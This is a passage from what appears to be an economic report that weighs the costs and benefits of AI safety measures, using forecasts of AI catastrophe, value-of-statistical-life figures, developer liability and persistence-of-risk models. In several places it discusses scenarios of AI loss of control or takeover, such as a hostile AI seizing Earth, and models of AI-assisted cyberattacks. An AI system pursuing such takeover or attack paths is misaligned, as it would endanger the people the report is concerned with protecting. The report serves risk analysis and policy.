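| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Other forecasts for 2100 fall in or near this range. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who in March 2026 put the chance of near or total human extinction by 2100 at 5%, including about 3 percentage points from AI. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 attributed about 10 percentage points of risk to AI.

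Individuals differ much more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Few of these figures cover only the next ten years. In September 2026, though, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

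### Why the estimates are so far apart

The estimates vary partly because they concern different events. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. That is 12 to 62 times their figures for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050. The superforecasters gave the smaller event a slightly higher chance, 70%. But Kauk cites an earlier tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts differed about tenfold on the chance of human extinction. The two groups may therefore disagree mainly about how often serious harm would escalate to extinction. Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill 10% of the population.

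Forecasters also differ in what they assume about everyone's response. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts estimated a 10% chance of over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. The baseline risk, p, should be the risk without the measure under consideration but with the other steps developers and governments will take anyway. A forecast that leaves those out is too high for this purpose.

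The choice of respondents matters about as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5%, three times the mean that researchers gave to nearly the same question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The audience had chosen to attend, so it may not be representative. Surveying only experts in building AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Those who do read about AI safety may do so because they were already worried.

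Even for a single set of answers, the estimate depends on the choice of summary statistic. An analyst who gives every respondent equal weight needs the mean for an expected-value calculation, and in the December 2024 survey the mean is almost twice the median. But the highest answers strongly affect the mean. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) combines its members' probabilities with a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to high answers. For three illustrative forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 3.7% and the geometric mean is 1%.

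### Fitting the estimates to ten years

If the risk is the same every year, a probability P over T years corresponds to a ten-year probability of

1 − (1 − P)^(10/T).

If the annual risk is constant, a 10% risk over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is a 1.4% risk over ten years. Samotsvety counted four large pandemics in the past century, or 4% a year, which gives a 33.5% chance of at least one in a decade.

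Assuming a constant yearly risk is convenient but probably wrong for AI. Someone who expects the dangerous period to begin and end within fifteen years could put the risk at 10% by 2100 and nearly 10% over the coming decade. Survey respondents may also give little thought to the period. When the 2023 question included a 100-year limit, the mean answer was 14.4%, only slightly lower than the 16.2% without one.

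The institute's forecasts can be used to estimate the risk by 2036 roughly, without assuming a constant rate for the whole century. Spreading the added risk evenly between 2030 and 2050 gives about 2.2% if progress is rapid and 0.4% if it is slow. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, though a commenter there disputes this reading of the answers. If the risk in the middle scenario is between the other two, the weighted average across the three scenarios is between 0.8% and 1.7%.

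In the running case, the lower illustrative value of p (1%) is close to what this panel's estimates imply, and the higher value (10%) is close to Hubinger's figure. The panel's estimates don't cover a permanent loss of control that most people survive, so its members would presumably give a somewhat higher number for catastrophe as defined here.

### Giving each step a probability

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power build risk models that describe a chain of events from a hazard to a harm, including whether each safeguard holds. They estimate the probability of each step instead of asking for one overall number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. In each, the expected yearly damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes per year,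 the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

The model estimates the probability that an attack succeeds by splitting it into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The attacker has to complete every step, so the model multiplies the probabilities of completing each one, given that the previous step worked. Murray and colleagues first set every value for a world without useful AI, using data on past attacks. They then asked how the values change if attackers have an AI system that can solve a given task from a cybersecurity test, which lets them use test results to estimate harm.

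Cybersecurity experts estimated the values for one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks against small companies. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For each value, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated again. A single model required 50 such estimates from each expert, so for the other eight the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, play five imaginary experts. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

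To combine the answers, a computer draws a random value for every factor from one expert's plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different experts. This produces a spread of possible damage, which tends to be lopsided. Murray and colleagues calculate the mean for quantities such as the number of attackers as (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are the ends of the range and m is the most likely value. For an illustrative range of 100 to 10,000 attackers with a most likely value of 500, the mean is about 2,000. In the ransomware model, the mean increase in damage was above the middle half of the simulated results.

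The estimates also span a very wide range. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its figure for the total increase in risk could be less than a tenth of the human figure. The imaginary experts agreed with each other more than the real ones did, perhaps only because they were less diverse. Kauk found similar agreement when he asked 241 language models for the probability of extinction or disempowerment, with 90% giving answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. He attributes the agreement mostly to the models' training data, which includes the published surveys, so it adds little to the evidence. The human experts had lapses too, and one of them put a value for attackers with AI at a third of the value without it.

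Small disagreements about the probability of each step become large when the probabilities are multiplied. If an attack has six steps and one expert gives each step an 80% chance of success while another gives 60%, their estimates for the whole attack are 26% and 5%. But some of this uncertainty cancels when estimating a measure's effect. A measure that halves the probability of one step halves the expected damage from that kind of attack, whether there are a hundred attackers or ten thousand. The effect on a pathway, e, may therefore be easier to estimate than the pathway's absolute risk, as long as the attackers don't respond by changing their methods or trying more often.

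Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and their models cover financial damage from crimes that have a long record. A model of AI catastrophe would have no comparable record. For loss of control, people disagree even about which steps would lead to it.

### The charge of false precision

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a more basic objection when the press reported on Hubinger's 10%, telling Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to being proved or disproved. A probability for an event that has never happened is hard to test, and writing it as a product of seven guesses doesn't make it easier to test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record on the arrival of human-level AI, so nobody can check whether the things they call 10%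 likely happen a tenth of the time. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when a Swedish newspaper polled 50 Nordic researchers about a catastrophe before 2050, one group replied that too little is known to give an estimate.

The usual reply is that someone who declines to estimate the reduction in risk still has to decide whether to adopt the measure. A government that rejects a $10 million measure as too expensive is acting as if the benefit were worth less than that. If it accepts the earlier illustrative figure of $1,000 trillion for the world's loss, it must think the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one in 100 million. Others can ask it to defend that number even if it never wrote it down.

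This reply is correct but fairly weak. It limits what the decider can consistently believe but gives no information about the actual risk. It also applies only if the decider refused because of the cost, and a government might have refused because it expected the measure to backfire. The reply also doesn't show that anyone needs a single number. Someone who can't choose between estimates of 0.1% and 10% can work out the decision for both and see whether it changes.

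The exact probability of catastrophe often won't change the decision. The discussion around Hanania's article includes the argument that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy. This holds when a measure's benefit is far above or far below its cost, but not when the two are close. For example, if a developer could lose $1 trillion and a $60 million measure removes 0.1% of the risk (all illustrative figures), the measure is worth $20 million to the developer at a 2% risk and $170 million at 17%, so it is worth its cost only at the higher risk.

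Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider AI risk estimates highly unreliable and warn that fixed limits on estimated risk could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend letting such estimates inform decisions without determining them. A company that wants to avoid a measure could likewise underestimate f by applying several discounts that each look reasonable. Murray and colleagues add that publishing the numbers at least lets experts find the step on which they disagree. This seems the best reason to write the guesses down, because a critic can challenge a multiplier of one half much more easily than a general feeling that the measure isn't worth it.

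### When f and p move together

In the earlier example of a dangerous and a fairly safe world, multiplying the average f by the average p overstated the cut in risk. The last term of this formula is the size of the error:

average of (f × p) = (average f) × (average p) + covariance of f and p.

The covariance is positive if f tends to be high where p is high, and negative if f tends to be low there. It is likely to be negative for a measure that targets one pathway. In the same two equally likely worlds, for example, p is 1% or 19%. If biological misuse contributes 0.2 percentage points of risk in both (again an illustrative figure), everything else contributes 0.8 points in the safer world and 18.8 points in the more dangerous one. A filter that removes half of the biological risk then lowers the total risk by 0.1 points in either world.

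The 0.1-point reduction is a relative cut of 10% in the safer world and about 0.5% in the dangerous one. Multiplying the average relative cut f (5.3%) by the average risk p (10%) gives 0.53 points, more than five times the true figure of 0.1. The filter works equally well in both worlds, and its relative cut is smaller in the dangerous one only because the other risks there are much larger.

If a measure instead targets those other risks and removes a tenth of them in both worlds, the true average cut is 0.98 points, and multiplying the averages gives 0.89, which is slightly too low. But if the dangerous world is dangerous because its AI systems are hard to control, the measure may remove a much smaller fraction of the risk there. The covariance is then negative, and multiplying the averages overstates the cut, as it did in the earlier example.

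Analysts can avoid this problem by estimating the absolute reduction in risk separately for each scenario and averaging only at the end. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has already forecast p separately for slow and rapid progress. If the institute asked the same experts how well a particular measure would work in each scenario, it could multiply each answer by the corresponding p and average the products.

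## Putting a value on the catastrophe avoided

Whether an absolute cut in risk justifies a $10 million cost depends on the size of the loss, L, so someone has to put a figure on it. Governments face the same problem when they decide how much to spend on guard rails and clean air, and they use the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) defines this as what people would pay for reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, they would pay $10 million in total and on average one fewer of them would die this year, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

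Most of the evidence comes from wages. Employers have to pay more for dangerous work, so economists compare pay and death rates across many jobs while trying to control for everything else that affects pay. Other researchers study what people spend on smoke detectors or safer cars, or use surveys to ask what they would pay to reduce a risk. Every method has weaknesses. Workers may misjudge how dangerous their jobs are, and people choose bicycle helmets partly for style. In surveys, people often fail to offer twice as much for twice the reduction in risk.

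For its 2013 guidance, the Department of Transportation found 15 wage studies that used a complete count of deaths at work. It discarded six, including two with implausibly high results of about $22 million and $36 million, and averaged the other nine to value a statistical life at $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. Prices and incomes have risen since, and the current figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million. The usual round figure of $10 million is therefore a little low.

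The term "value of a statistical life" causes misunderstanding. The figure isn't what a particular person is worth, or what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. It also isn't the victim's lost earnings, which analysts used in the 1960s and 1970s and which most people thought far too low. Because it covers only deaths, it would put the loss at zero if AI systems permanently took control from humans but left everybody alive. Anyone who thinks that outcome terrible has to value it in some other way.

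### The break-even for the running case

About 340 million people live in the United States. At $10 million per life, the death of all of them would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. The $40 trillion used in the earlier example of a country this size was an invented figure and is evidently too low. A measure that costs $10 million breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by $10 million / $3,400 trillion, or about 3 in a billion. The $60 million version breaks even at about 18 in a billion.

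In the running case, the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 or 0.5 percentage points, which is worth $1.7 trillion or $17 trillion. Even if the relative cut is only 0.15%, the last figure in the earlier list of illustrative adjustments, and the baseline risk is 1%, the benefit is $51 billion. That is about 80 times the $625 million upper bound on the cost of a training method that slows all of a company's research computing by 6%, so the cost of chips almost never determines whether such a measure is worthwhile for society.

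Such a low threshold is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody can distinguish a measure that lowers the risk by 3 in a billion from one that raises it by that much. If the measure raises the risk, the same $3,400 trillion applies to the expected harm. Adopting it therefore requires good reasons to think that it lowers the risk at all, and that this benefit outweighs its other drawbacks, such as delay.

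### From one measure to a national budget

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the value of a statistical life to argue that the US government spends far too little on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Other writers base the case for prevention on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in risk, which voters would never accept. They think the cost-benefit rules that US agencies already follow are enough to justify spending more.

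Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in one is at least five in nine. They propose preventive measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they judge that these would lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

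Shulman and Thornley then choose assumptions that count against the package. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. They also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and the whole benefit comes ten years later, and they discount that benefit at 7% a year. Discounting reduces the benefit from $1.27 trillion to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. With assumptions they find more reasonable (a 0.5-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

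The weak point is the assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may well be right, but it's a judgment of plausibility, and on their cautious assumptions the package costs more than it is worth if the true cut is half as large. Most of the package's spending is also on risks other than AI. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes to biosecurity.

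The same cautious assumptions barely change the conclusion in the running case. They lower L to about $670 trillion, so a $10 million measure breaks even if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by 15 in a billion, instead of 3 in a billion.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks how large the whole budget for reducing AI risk should be. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was the ideal amount. The comparison mainly shows that countries do make sacrifices on this scale.

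In his central calculation, a life is worth $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Since the payment protects all of a person's remaining years, it makes sense to spread it out. Over two decades, it comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

But $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely, and spending may remove only part of it. Jones therefore models the risk that remains after spending an amount x as

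p(x) = p₀ × (1 − φ) + p₀ × φ × e^(−αx).

Here p₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes that fraction. In his baseline case, p₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best plan in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

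When Jones changed one assumption at a time, still counting only people now alive, optimal spending ranged from 5.9% to 23.2% of GDP. He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. In a third of the runs, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

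These shares of GDP seem too high even on Jones's own assumptions. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so ten years at 15.8% comes to $49 trillion. Lowering the risk to 340 million Americans by a third of a percentage point saves about 1.1 million lives in expectation, at $43 million each, which is more than four times the value Jones puts on a life. This is probably because the model weighs ten years of spending against the loss of only one year's consumption. Counting all ten years would reduce the baseline answer to zero, and spending would become worthwhile only at a risk above about 2.4%.

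The answer then depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, the first $10 million removes about one ten-millionth of the risk. In the running case, $10 million removes 5% of it, several hundred thousand times as much. That gap is a good reason to distrust the 5%, though it is possible, since a well-chosen technical fix can reduce risk far more per dollar than the average dollar of a programme that absorbs a large part of the economy.

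### Large risks and limited wealth

A loss of $3,400 trillion is about 110 times US GDP, so a critic can fairly ask how a country could value anything at more than it could ever pay. The figure comes from multiplying up a rate that holds for small risks, and isn't a price anyone would pay. The Department of Transportation itself warns that the rate stops working when the yearly payment becomes a substantial part of a person's income.

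The risk reductions in the running case are mostly small enough for the rate to apply. A cut of 0.05 percentage points is five in 10,000, which at $10 million per life is worth $5,000 to each person, or $500 a year for ten years. A cut of 0.5 points would be worth $50,000, which many households couldn't pay. But the measure costs only about three cents per American, so people's willingness to pay could be a tiny fraction of these sums without changing the decision. Even with L capped at one year's GDP, a $10 million measure breaks even if it lowers the risk by about one in 3 million.

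Larger risks require a model of how much more each dollar matters as people give up more of what they have. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner build one around an imaginary planner who decides on behalf of humanity. The planner gets utility from consumption C according to

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

and extinction reduces utility to zero. The parameter θ measures risk aversion. The higher it is, the faster additional consumption loses its value. When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed, so the riches that advanced AI might bring can hardly make up for a chance of extinction. Most empirical estimates of θ are above 1, and there the planner would give up almost all consumption to remove the risk.

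Growiec and Prettner present θ = 1, where utility is the logarithm of consumption, as the conservative case. They assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year and that the planner discounts future utility at 3% a year. On those assumptions the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption, every year and forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. From their definitions one can work out the share for any risk q:

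share = 1 − e^(−q × (ln C₀ + g/r)),

where C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, g is the growth rate and r is the discount rate. For the running case's cuts of 0.05 and 0.5 percentage points, the planner would give up about 1% and 10% of consumption.

These shares rest on generous assumptions. The 87.5% share implies that C₀ is about 47,000 times subsistence, a level hardly anyone lives at. If C₀ is 100 instead, the planner would still give up 77% to remove the 10% risk. If growth is also only 5% a year, the share falls to 47%. The planner also cares about an endless future, while Jones's baseline includes only people now alive. Finally, the shares are what the planner would give up for complete safety, which no known measure can provide.

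### When everyone dies at once

The workers in the wage studies die one at a time, and their families and everyone else survive. The same value may not apply when everybody dies together. Parents pay for their own safety partly so they can keep supporting their children, and that reason disappears if the children die too. But most parents would pay far more to keep their children alive than to protect themselves.

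Shulman and Thornley argue for a higher value, because dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic is worse than dying in a car crash. They point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have recommended a higher value for cancer deaths than for accidental deaths. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds an argument from evolution. A population can have children to replace members who die separately, but it can't recover if everyone dies at once. Evolution may therefore have made people more wary of a shared risk than of an equal risk that each person faces alone.

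Neither argument yields a number, but they suggest that $10 million is more likely to be too low than too high for this purpose. An underestimate does no harm if the measure is cheap enough to be justified even at that figure.

### Cheaper ways to save lives

Americans would pay at most $10 million to save a life, but it is sensible to look for cheaper ways to save lives. Suppose a charity in a poor country can save a life for $5,000. It could then save 2,000 people with $10 million, so the safety measure should save more than 2,000 people for the same amount.

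The measure does so easily in the running case. With a baseline risk of 1% and a relative cut of 5%, it saves 170,000 American lives in expectation, at $59 each. With a relative cut of 0.15%, it saves 5,100, at about $2,000 each. The $60 million version would then cost almost $12,000 per life, more than the charity does. But an analyst who counts the foreign lives saved by the charity should also count those saved by the measure. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the $60 million version costs about $500 per life.

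The comparison also assumes that somebody could spend the money either way. A developer that skips a safety measure will probably spend the $10 million on more chips, not mosquito nets. A government deciding whether to require the measure can ignore the charity, but the comparison matters to a philanthropist or a government with money of its own to spend. Expected values also don't show how much more certain the charity's results are. The safety measure saves nobody in nearly every possible future, so the philanthropist may prefer the charity.

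The objection is much more serious for Jones's national budgets, because at $43 million per life, almost any other public health programme would be a better use of the money.

### What the developer stands to lose

Executives who consider only their company's finances would use the company's value as L. The table compares the resulting break-evens, assuming for illustration that the developer is worth $1 trillion.

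| Loss counted | L | Break-even cut for a $10 million measure, per billion | Break-even cut for a $60 million measure, per billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Americans, at $10 million each | $3,400 trillion | 3 | 18 |
| Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions | $670 trillion | 15 | 90 |
| One year of US GDP | $31 trillion | 320 | 1,900 |
| The developer's own value | $1 trillion | 10,000 | 60,000 |

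A cut of 0.05 percentage points is 500,000 in a billion, far above every figure in the table. A developer that expected a cut this large would adopt either version of the measure out of self-interest, since the cut would be worth $500 million to it.

The developer's interests diverge from the public's when the measure is less effective. Cutting a 1% risk by a relative 0.15% lowers the probability of catastrophe by 15 in a million. That reduction is worth $51 billion to Americans but only $15 million to the developer, which would accept the version of the measure that costs $10 million and refuse the one that costs $60 million. If its investors discount a loss ten years away at 7% a year, the $15 million shrinks to under $8 million and the developer refuses both. Counting the lives of its staff changes little, since an illustrative 5,000 employees valued at $10 million each would raise L,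 the developer's loss in a catastrophe, by only 5%.

Jones describes the labs' effects on everyone else as huge externalities (costs that a decision-maker imposes on other people) and concludes that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. Liability can make a company bear such costs, but it does little about the worst case, because the company would have nothing left for a court to take.

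Liability can still reduce the risk of catastrophe indirectly, by giving developers a reason to prevent smaller disasters. To illustrate, suppose an AI-assisted attack would kill 50,000 people, a loss of $500 billion at $10 million per life, and would cost the developer $50 billion in lost business. Suppose the measure lowers the probability of such an attack by 0.1 percentage points. Without liability, that reduction is worth $50 million to the developer, slightly less than the $60 million version costs. With full liability, it is worth $550 million. Liability has this indirect effect only if the same measure prevents both small and large disasters.

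Compulsory insurance would make developers pay every year for a remote risk. If a developer had to carry $100 billion of cover, and the measure lowered the yearly probability of a full claim from 0.10% to 0.09%, a fair premium would fall by $10 million a year (again illustrative). But the insurer would lower the premium only if it believed in that difference, and without a record of past claims it would know no more about f than anyone else. No insurer has the $3,400 trillion needed to cover the worst case.

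A government could also charge developers in advance for the risk they create. It couldn't collect the full charge, because the 0.05-point cut in risk alone is worth $1.7 trillion to Americans and the developer is worth $1 trillion. Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and spend the proceeds on safety research. That would raise money, but it wouldn't reward a developer for choosing a safer training method, and it would slightly increase the cost of any measure that needs more chips. When a measure costs little and the public benefit is this large, requiring it is probably simpler than pricing the risk accurately.

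## Checking whether a cut in near-term risk lasts

Valuing each life saved at $10 million assumes that a person who escapes a catastrophe can expect a normal lifespan afterwards. If the next decade is as dangerous as this one, that person may die in a later catastrophe, so surviving this decade is worth less. The problem is larger for anyone who also counts future generations, because a long future contains many more chances for a catastrophe.

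### The constant-risk model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this effect in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), and Adamczewski developed it in *The expected value of the long-term future* (2017; his 2018 manuscript is under the name Sittler). The model divides the future into equal periods, such as decades or centuries. Each period is worth v if humanity survives it and has the same probability r of a catastrophe that permanently ends all value. This report defines catastrophe more broadly, so it includes a disaster that killed half of humanity, even though the survivors' future would still have value.

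Humanity survives the first period with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …].

If S is the sum in brackets, multiplying S by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term, 1 − r. So S − (1 − r) × S = 1 − r, which gives S = (1 − r) / r. The future is worth v × (1 − r) / r, which equals the value of 4 periods if r is 20% and 999 periods if r is 0.1%.

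Now suppose a measure cuts the risk by a fraction f in the first period only. The chance of surviving that period rises by f × r. Those who survive it get the period itself, worth v, plus a future just like the original one, worth v × (1 − r) / r. Together these come to v / r, so the gain is

f × r × v / r = f × v.

If the running case's baseline risk applied to every decade, a 5% relative cut in this decade's risk would add 5% of a decade, or six months, to human existence. Because r cancels out, this holds whether the baseline risk is 1% or 10%. Removing all of this decade's risk would add only ten years.

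### Why a higher risk doesn't help

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) used this model to argue that, if risk is constant, a high risk of extinction does not support the view that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important. Many people who hold that view think extinction is quite likely this century and take the high risk as support. A higher risk means the measure removes more danger, but it also shortens the future that survivors can expect, and the two effects cancel exactly.

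Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, but comparing equal absolute cuts instead weakens the pessimist's argument further. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05 × v if the risk is 20% per period and 0.5 × v if it is 2%. Assuming that later periods are worth more doesn't help the argument either. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth period is worth ten times the first, the gain becomes f × v / r. A relative cut of 10% is then worth 0.5 × v at a risk of 20% and 50 × v at a risk of 0.2%.

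Even so, a measure that gave the whole human race six more months would be an excellent use of $10 million. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk is astronomically more valuable than other good causes, such as fighting poverty.

### If the danger passes

Suppose instead that the risk is r in the first period and falls to a lower level, q, in every later one. The survivors' future is then worth v / q, and the gain becomes

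f × r × v / q = f × v × r / q.

With r at 10% and q at 0.1%, the gain is 100 times as large as under constant risk. In the running case, the same 5% cut adds 50 years of human existence if the baseline risk is 10%, and 5 years if it is 1%. Here, a high present risk does make the measure more valuable, as most people would expect.

The fall has to come soon, though. If the dangerous era lasts N periods, humanity must also get through the other N − 1 to reach safety, which multiplies the main part of the gain by (1 − r)^(N−1). Adamczewski works through a case in which the risk stays at 10% for ten centuries and then drops to 0.1%. The gain is about 39 × f × v. Thorstad uses a more dangerous era, with a risk of 20% per century, again followed by 0.1%. There a relative cut of 10% this century is worth 16 centuries if the era lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and a tenth of a century if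 it lasts fifty. (A sentence in the draft gives 160 for the two-century case, but that is the table's value for a later risk of 0.01%.)

He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend and should do almost anything to lower that risk. If the person faced the same odds every day for a year, they would almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

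### Whether the risk is likely to fall

The "time of perils" view, named after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that humanity is passing through a short dangerous era with lasting safety beyond it. Anyone who hopes for a very long future has to believe some version of this view, though that hope is not evidence that the risk will fall. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the chance of surviving forever as e^(−H), where H is the risk per unit of time added up over the whole future. If that risk never falls toward zero, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain. If it starts at 10% per period and halves every period (illustrative numbers), humanity has an 81% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

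Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect risk to fall eventually. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they'll give up more consumption for safety. In their model, a government that sets policy well, even one that discounts the future, can let risk rise while the country is poor and then reduce it quickly enough for long-term survival to be possible. In an earlier version, consumption caused the risk, and Thorstad objected that the worst dangers come from technology. The 2024 model largely resolves that objection by tying risk directly to technology. It doesn't address his other objection, that real governments underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and to people not yet born.

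The forum post *The discount rate is not zero* argues that the risk will stay well above zero because old threats remain, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technology keeps getting cheaper. Its guess for the long-run risk is one in 10,000 a year, which gives humanity about 8,200 more years on average. Shulman (2022) replied in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* that the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to stop engineered diseases, space settlements to survive local disasters, and trustworthy AI systems to enforce treaties and hold off hostile AI. Thorstad doubts that settlements would help soon enough. A colony on Mars protects well against an asteroid, but probably not against a hostile AI that has already taken over Earth.

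Whether a cut in risk lasts depends heavily on where the danger comes from. Adamczewski points out that if it comes from a few causes, surviving for a thousand centuries would be strong evidence that people had dealt with them. But inventing new technologies may be more like drawing balls from an urn in which a few are deadly. If humanity has to develop 500 technologies before it runs out of dangerous ones, and each carries a 1% risk, its chance of surviving them all is under 1%.

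The most popular argument that risk will fall appeals to AI. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, limited his claim to arguments that don't appeal to AI, and the later paper sets AI aside in a footnote. One reader of Harris's summary of the paper complained that AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. The post *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that AI could make risk fall, because building superintelligent AI may be a danger that humanity faces only once and, if the transition goes well, the resulting systems might also suppress the other threats.

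Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* breaks the AI version into 18 premises, including that the trustworthy AI is powerful enough to deal with every other threat, that no malicious group ever controls it, and that it stays trustworthy through all its successors. If all 18 are necessary and independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true, the whole story has a 0.0004% chance of being true. At 75% each, the chance is 0.56%. Rethink Priorities warns against taking these figures seriously, since some premises may be unnecessary and people who multiply a long list of guesses tend to get a result that is too low. Thorstad doubts the story for the simpler reason that quantities in nature rarely rise for a while, drop almost to nothing and then stay there forever.

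But even a small chance that the risk will fall can greatly increase the expected gain from cutting it now. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk drops from 10% to 0.1% after the first period, and otherwise it stays at 10%. The expected gain is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about 6 times f × v. Shulman cites the economist Martin Weitzman for the general point that the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods. *Extinction risk and longtermism* mentions two estimates of the yearly extinction risk, 0.1% and 0.01%. At 0.1%, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. If the two estimates are equally likely to be right, its chance is 18%.

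The same arithmetic can produce almost any answer, depending on the guess about later risk. If that risk could be as low as one in a million per period, even the 0.56% chance raises the expected gain more than 500-fold. A developer deciding whether to spend $10 million on a filter shouldn't rely on such a guess if possible, so it makes sense to check first whether the filter is worth its cost without counting the distant future.

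### Three generations of models

The same reasoning applies if each period is a generation of AI models. In the table, each of three generations carries an illustrative 10% risk of catastrophe, and the measure cuts risk by 5% in relative terms. The entries show how many of 100,000 possible histories end in each generation.

| | End in generation 1 | End in generation 2 | End in generation 3 | Survive all three |
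| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No measure | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,100 | 72,900 |
| Protects generation 1 only | 9,500 | 9,050 | 8,145 | 73,305 |
| Carries over to all three | 9,500 | 8,597 | 7,781 | 74,122 |
| Moves catastrophes to generation 3 | 9,500 | 9,000 | 8,600 | 72,900 |

A measure that protects only the first generation saves 500 histories in that generation, but 95 of them end in the next two, leaving 405. If the protection carries over in full, 1,222 more histories survive, about three times as many. If half of the effect is lost at each change of generation, 711 more survive. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, lets the persistence of an effect vary between none and full. In the last row, the measure delays 500 catastrophes by two generations but prevents none.

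All three versions of the measure give the same result in the first generation, so a developer that evaluates only its current model can't tell them apart. It also has to consider what happens to later models. A data filter, for example, does nothing for a later model unless the developer filters that model's training text too. Repeating all the work for each model would roughly triple the compute used along with the benefit. The developer gets more benefit per unit of compute if most of the compute goes into preparation it can reuse, as it did for the filter O'Brien and colleagues built.

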